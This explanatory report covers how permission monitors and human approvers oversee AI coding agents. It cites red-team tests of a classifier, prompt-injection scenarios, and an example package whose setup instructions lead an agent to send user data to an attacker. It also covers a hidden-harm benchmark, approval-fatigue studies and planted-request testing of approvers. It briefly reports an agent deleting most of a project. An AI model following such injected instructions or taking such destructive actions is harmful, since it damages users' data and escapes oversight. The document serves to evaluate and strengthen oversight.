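Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack auto mode. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

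Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without those checks, the test provides little evidence of how well auto mode would stop an agent that had already followed an attacker's instructions.

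The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real and that he believed auto mode was better than constant approval requests. He also noted that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. His example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the program it starts sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

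*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested dangers of this kind. Its simplest example is the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the files from an earlier build and rebuilds the project. A separate file, the Makefile, determines which files the command deletes. In one project, it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command must give the same answer in both cases.

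An evaluation of auto mode used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, such as leaking a password or weakening a security control. The second contains 102 tasks in which the tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
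|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Caper, the system Wu and colleagues propose, runs the command in a sandbox without network access and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

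These results are much less favourable to auto mode than the 89 per cent in the tester experiment, but they don't measure the product as sold, because Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with gpt-5.6-luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The runs without approval also used a different agent program, so part of the gap between the top two rows may not be due to auto mode. On the hidden-harm tasks, that gap is nine tasks and could be due to chance. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is fairer, because both ran inside Claude Code with the same models.

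The experiment also compared the effects of evidence and background information. Given only the command, the reviewing model let 44.1 per cent of the hidden-harm tasks end in harm and blocked 52.0 per cent of the harmless twins. Adding the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6 per cent, but the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. It had become more likely to block, but no better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones. Given the command and the record of its effects, the model let 1.0 per cent of the tasks end in harm and blocked none of the twins. A human approver who receives a long conversation but no record of effects would face the same problem.

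Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions. OwnYourAI's summary of the paper for businesses reports that, on 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of those it should have stopped. This was partly because 36.8 per cent of the actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. But Ji and colleagues still found a miss rate of 70.3 per cent among the actions the classifier did judge. The paper dates from April 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo's tests.

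Auto mode therefore seems good at recognising plain danger in a command's text. It seems much weaker when the danger lies in a file or program that the command uses, or when the user's instructions don't make clear what they authorise. The tester experiment supports preferring auto mode to a distracted person, but it covered only plainly dangerous commands. It gives no reason to expect auto mode to catch 89 per cent of data leaks assembled over several steps.

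### Switching prompts off and clicking through them

Some users avoid the prompts entirely. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval of every action. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, so six reports involved both problems.

According to Zhong and colleagues, users resort to automatic approval because the alternative can mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Sandboxes create similar pressure. When a command fails inside one, the agent program often offers to rerun it outside, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

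The 80 reports involving automatic approval don't show how much riskier it is. They make up 28 per cent of the 290 reports collected, and by Anthropic's count a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the reports cover many products and two years, but their similarity is no sign of extra risk. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. The 80 reports do establish that some damage happens without anyone seeing a request, and a better-designed request can't prevent that damage.

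In interviews that Salerno and colleagues conducted between June and August 2026, software practitioners described paying less attention to approval requests over time. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that agents lose their speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

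A later survey asked 107 practitioners how they handle requests:

| Reported behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The volunteers were describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than reported. The interviews are weak evidence of how common each habit is, but they show that rubber-stamping isn't always due to laziness or ignorance. Many practitioners save their attention for requests that look risky or out of place, which works as long as dangerous requests look that way.

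### Habit, heeded warnings and rare targets

Research on older kinds of dialog helps explain these habits. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog shown to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. The look of the dialog triggered the habit even though the request was new to them.

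Some warnings remain effective despite habit, however. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's warnings and 70.2 per cent of Chrome's. Users behaved very differently in the two browsers when warned about the same kind of danger, so a high click-through rate depends partly on the warning and what triggers it.

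Heeding a browser's malware warning is also easier than refusing an agent's request. Someone who heeds the warning loses one web page and can usually find another, while refusing the agent may stop work that the person asked for and is waiting for.

People also miss things that they rarely encounter, even when their only task is to look for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned to expect nothing and stopped searching sooner, though the tools were just as easy to see.

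Those percentages come from visual search and don't transfer to reading approval requests, but their direction fits the studies of approval. People refused 59.6 per cent of the overreach when it made up 7 of 18 requests, and 45 per cent of the violations shown in the CCL study's conventional prompt, where half of the requests were violations. They refused 13.6 per cent when there was one dangerous command in a coding session. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this pattern to rarity alone.

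### Requests that come less often and take longer to read

None of these studies contains field data on history-dependent requests. Anthropic's approval rates and tester experiment concern prompts about single commands, and the file reports and practitioner interviews don't separate history-dependent requests from other kinds. Wang and colleagues' survey found no production system that used trust labels, so requests based on those labels were probably rare outside research. The CCL study did test history-dependent requests, but each person answered only 12, too few to show how attention changes over weeks of use. Any conclusions about these requests in daily work must therefore be inferred from other kinds of approval.

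The habits practitioners describe would serve them badly here. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1 per cent of respondents were more willing to allow read-only actions, and most examined unexpected actions more closely. In the invoice example, every step looks routine, so nothing would prompt a second look. Familiarity is misleading too, because the user may have approved an identical call the day before, when report.csv contained only totals.

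In the tester experiment, paying attention would have been enough to catch the dangerous command, because it was on the screen. To catch a history-dependent violation, the approver also needs to see the earlier steps. The CCL volunteers, who did not see those steps, approved 55 per cent of the violations, although they knew that reviewing was their job.

Reviewing those steps takes time that approvers may not have. The volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with CCL, about twice as long as with the conventional prompt. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes, and few developers would keep that up. Five would take under three minutes. The fuller request is realistic only if the monitor handles most calls another way.

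Sending approvers fewer requests gives them more time for each one, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare violations. An approver who gets only two requests a week could still find, after a year, that all of them were false alarms, and would then have no reason to expect the next one to be different.

Böhme and Köpsell's result is a reason to make history-dependent requests look different from other prompts. If the request to send report.csv uses the same box and buttons as a hundred prompts about shell commands, the approver may dismiss it with the same click. A different layout that states the consequence first would at least not trigger that habit immediately. The effect could wear off if most of these requests also turned out to be harmless.

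The choice of approver matters for the same reason. A developer who has just answered 60 prompts is likely to answer the next one out of habit. The person in finance responsible for the rule about bank details may see only a few requests a month, and is likely to recognise a bad one. But they haven't followed the task, so they depend entirely on the evidence in the request.

History-dependent rules also tend to produce approval requests in bursts. For example, one untrusted email can lead to ten requests. An approver may read the first and approve the other nine without reading them, which is where an attacker would want the harmful call to be. Combining the requests into one prompt avoids the repetition, but it only helps if the approver can see all ten calls and refuse one without refusing the rest.

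## Testing whether approvers catch violations

An organisation's approval log shows how often people approve requests and how long they take, but not whether they would refuse a bad request. A careful approver and someone clicking at random can have the same approval rate.

A one-second response shows that the approver didn't read the full invoice request. A long response time is little evidence that they did, and even reading the request doesn't guarantee good judgment. In the interface study by Hossain and colleagues, people using the chronological log took longer than those using CCL but approved no fewer violations.

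*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, applies this to how banks describe their agents. Its autonomy level T2 requires a person to approve every material action. To claim T2, a bank needs software that asks for approval and logs showing that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent belongs at T3, the level for agents that handle whole tasks and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. The draft doesn't settle which log patterns prove careful review, and it also proposes testing reviewers directly.

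### Planted requests

A planted request asks the approver to allow an action that breaks a rule, but the system blocks the action whatever the answer. The tester knows that the right answer is "refuse", so every approval is a miss. For the invoice rule, a test could work like this:

1. The rule's owner confirms that nobody should approve the action.
2. The tester creates a file of invented invoice rows and a record of the steps that produced it.
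3. The usual interface shows the request among real ones.
4. The system records the answer and discards the call.
5. The approver learns that it was a test and sees any evidence they missed.

Without the first step, the tester might count a legitimate exception as a mistake. For example, the user and the auditor might have agreed on the send by telephone.

If an approver's answer to a test call has other effects, the monitor must discard those along with the call. For example, the approver might tick a box that allows similar sends until the audit closes. A planted payment must not count towards the team's budget, and the test must not appear in the agent's trajectory.

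Anthropic's tester experiment changed the text of a real prompt, so the tester was answering about a command the agent hadn't proposed. In real work, the system would have to ask again about the actual command.

The tests should resemble the violations the organisation fears. If they contain only obvious violations, the results will overstate how well approvers catch real ones. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so some planted requests should arrive after many others or in the middle of a burst.

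### Evidence from airport screening

Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with a technique called threat image projection. The system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent of them. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

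Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score on the projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of finding the real item.

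However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected items. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones. A team that refuses 90 per cent of planted requests may likewise refuse a smaller share of real violations.

One reason could be that screeners recognise the projected images. Detection rates rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity. Some images also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that about one image in six has a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They calculated that without the alignment flaws, screeners would have missed 12.8 per cent of threats instead of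 11.7 per cent.

That effect is small, but a badly made planted request could be much easier to recognise, for example by an unfamiliar supplier or a suspiciously short history. Testers can reduce this risk by building planted requests from copies of real tasks and replacing them regularly.

Planting violations to test approvers also changes how they behave. Airports insert fake threat images into baggage X-rays partly because people often miss things they rarely see. Planted requests could keep approvers alert in the same way, but the measured refusal rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

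Nobody has yet shown that the method works for approval requests as it does for bags. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists as an open question whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real operations.

### Separating judgment from caution

As in the CCL study, the tester also needs the approval rate for legitimate requests, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every violation. To measure it, the tester can plant harmless requests or have a second reviewer judge a sample of real ones without seeing the approver's decision.

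Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every request arouses some level of suspicion, that violations arouse more on average, and that the approver refuses anything above a personal threshold. Let H be the share of violations refused and F the share of harmless requests refused. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is how well the approver distinguishes violations from harmless requests. It is 0 for someone who refuses both equally often, whether that is 3 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. The second, c, is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means the approver refuses more readily.

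Hossain and colleagues didn't calculate either measure. The values below apply the formulas to their pooled counts. For the conventional prompt, people refused 54 of 120 violations and 10 of 120 harmless requests:

d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26

| Interface | Violations refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
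| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| CCL | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With more evidence, people told violations from harmless requests more accurately and also refused more readily. The model can be used to estimate roughly how much each change contributed. If people using the conventional prompt had refused 14.2 per cent of harmless requests, as CCL users did, but their judgment had not improved, they would have approved about 43 per cent of violations instead of 55. Greater readiness to refuse therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 31-point drop in violations approved between the two interfaces, and better judgment accounts for the rest.

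These values are uncertain. If all the decisions were independent, the 0.52 gap in d′ between the prompt and CCL would be slightly less than twice its standard error, and the 0.17 gap between the log and CCL would be smaller than its standard error. The real uncertainty is larger because each participant made 12 decisions, so the decisions were not independent.

### How many violations get through both stages

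A violation can take effect because the monitor misses it or because the approver accepts it. If the monitor catches a share m of violations and the approver accepts a share a of those it catches, the share that gets through is

(1 − m) + m × a.

CCL's monitor caught 89.2 per cent of violations. The result depends heavily on the approver:

With CCL's volunteers: 0.108 + 0.892 × 0.242 ≈ 0.32

With Anthropic's testers: 0.108 + 0.892 × 0.864 ≈ 0.88

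These results illustrate the formula and don't predict how any real system would perform, because the rates come from studies with different tasks and reviewers. The monitor's rate also counts six "unknown" verdicts as misses. If the system blocked those calls, about 27 and 83 per cent of violations would get through.

The formula is most useful for deciding what to improve. If approvers accept 86.4 per cent of the violations they see, a perfect monitor would reduce the total share of violations that get through only from 88 to 86 per cent. Perfect approvers would reduce it to 11 per cent, as would automatically denying every flagged call.

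Requests planted at the approval screen measure only a. To test both stages, the organisation can run the whole forbidden sequence in a copy of the agent's environment, where the monitor has to catch it before an approver sees anything.

### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose approvers refuse all 30 planted requests. If they really missed 10 per cent of violations, they would still have a 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent chance of a perfect score. The result therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 10 per cent. In general, when nobody misses any of n requests, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

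1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Planted requests, none missed | Miss rate probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Much smaller tests can show that an approval step is failing badly. For example, approvers who performed like Anthropic's testers would accept about nine of ten planted requests. The limits in the table apply only to violations like the planted ones, so refusals of 30 easy violations are little evidence that approvers would catch a leak that passes through several files.

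Scoring individuals takes far more data. At the airport, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 projected threats. The screeners saw about 345 every six months. An approver who gets five requests a day, 3 per cent of them planted, would see about 19 in the same period.

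Most organisations should therefore pool the results and use them to judge the approval step, including its interface and workload, rather than to rank employees. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also calls for labour protections and safeguards against using the tests to punish people. Approvers who fear punishment for a miss may start refusing everything, which would appear as a drop in approvals of legitimate actions.

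### What the audit record must keep

After an incident, an investigator needs to know whether the approver had the evidence and ignored it or never saw it. The system can't reconstruct this later from the current rules and files, because both may have changed. It should save the following with each answer:

| Item | What to save | What it allows an investigator to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | The exact wording in force, and the clause the call broke | Whether the monitor applied the right rule |
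| Evidence shown | The request as displayed, the exact call, the identifiers of the earlier steps, and a digest of any attachment | Whether a careful reader could have spotted the violation |
| Approver | Their identity, and their authority over this rule | Whether they had the right to waive it |
| Scope | One call, or a standing exception with its limits | Whether a later call was covered |
| Time | When the agent asked, and when the approver opened the request, answered it and the call ran | Whether the approval was stale |

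The record should also mark planted requests, so that nobody later mistakes a test for an incident. The approver mustn't see that mark before answering.

Investigators also need to trust that nobody has edited the record. SAFR, a proposal by Singapore's central bank for financial agents, includes an audit log that reveals tampering. The agent should not be able to write to this log. Access to the log should also be limited, because a saved request may contain the same confidential rows that the rule was meant to protect.

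### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some organisations will have a legal reason to test their approvers. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* summarises the article as requiring that overseers can monitor the system for anomalies and understand its outputs, and that they do not rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

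Article 14 doesn't require planted requests or set a maximum miss rate. But a company that relies on human approval for oversight will struggle to argue that this oversight is effective if its approvers accept most violations in a test.

The requirement doesn't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

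Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for. An agent that screens job applicants probably falls within these categories, while one that reconciles supplier invoices probably doesn't.
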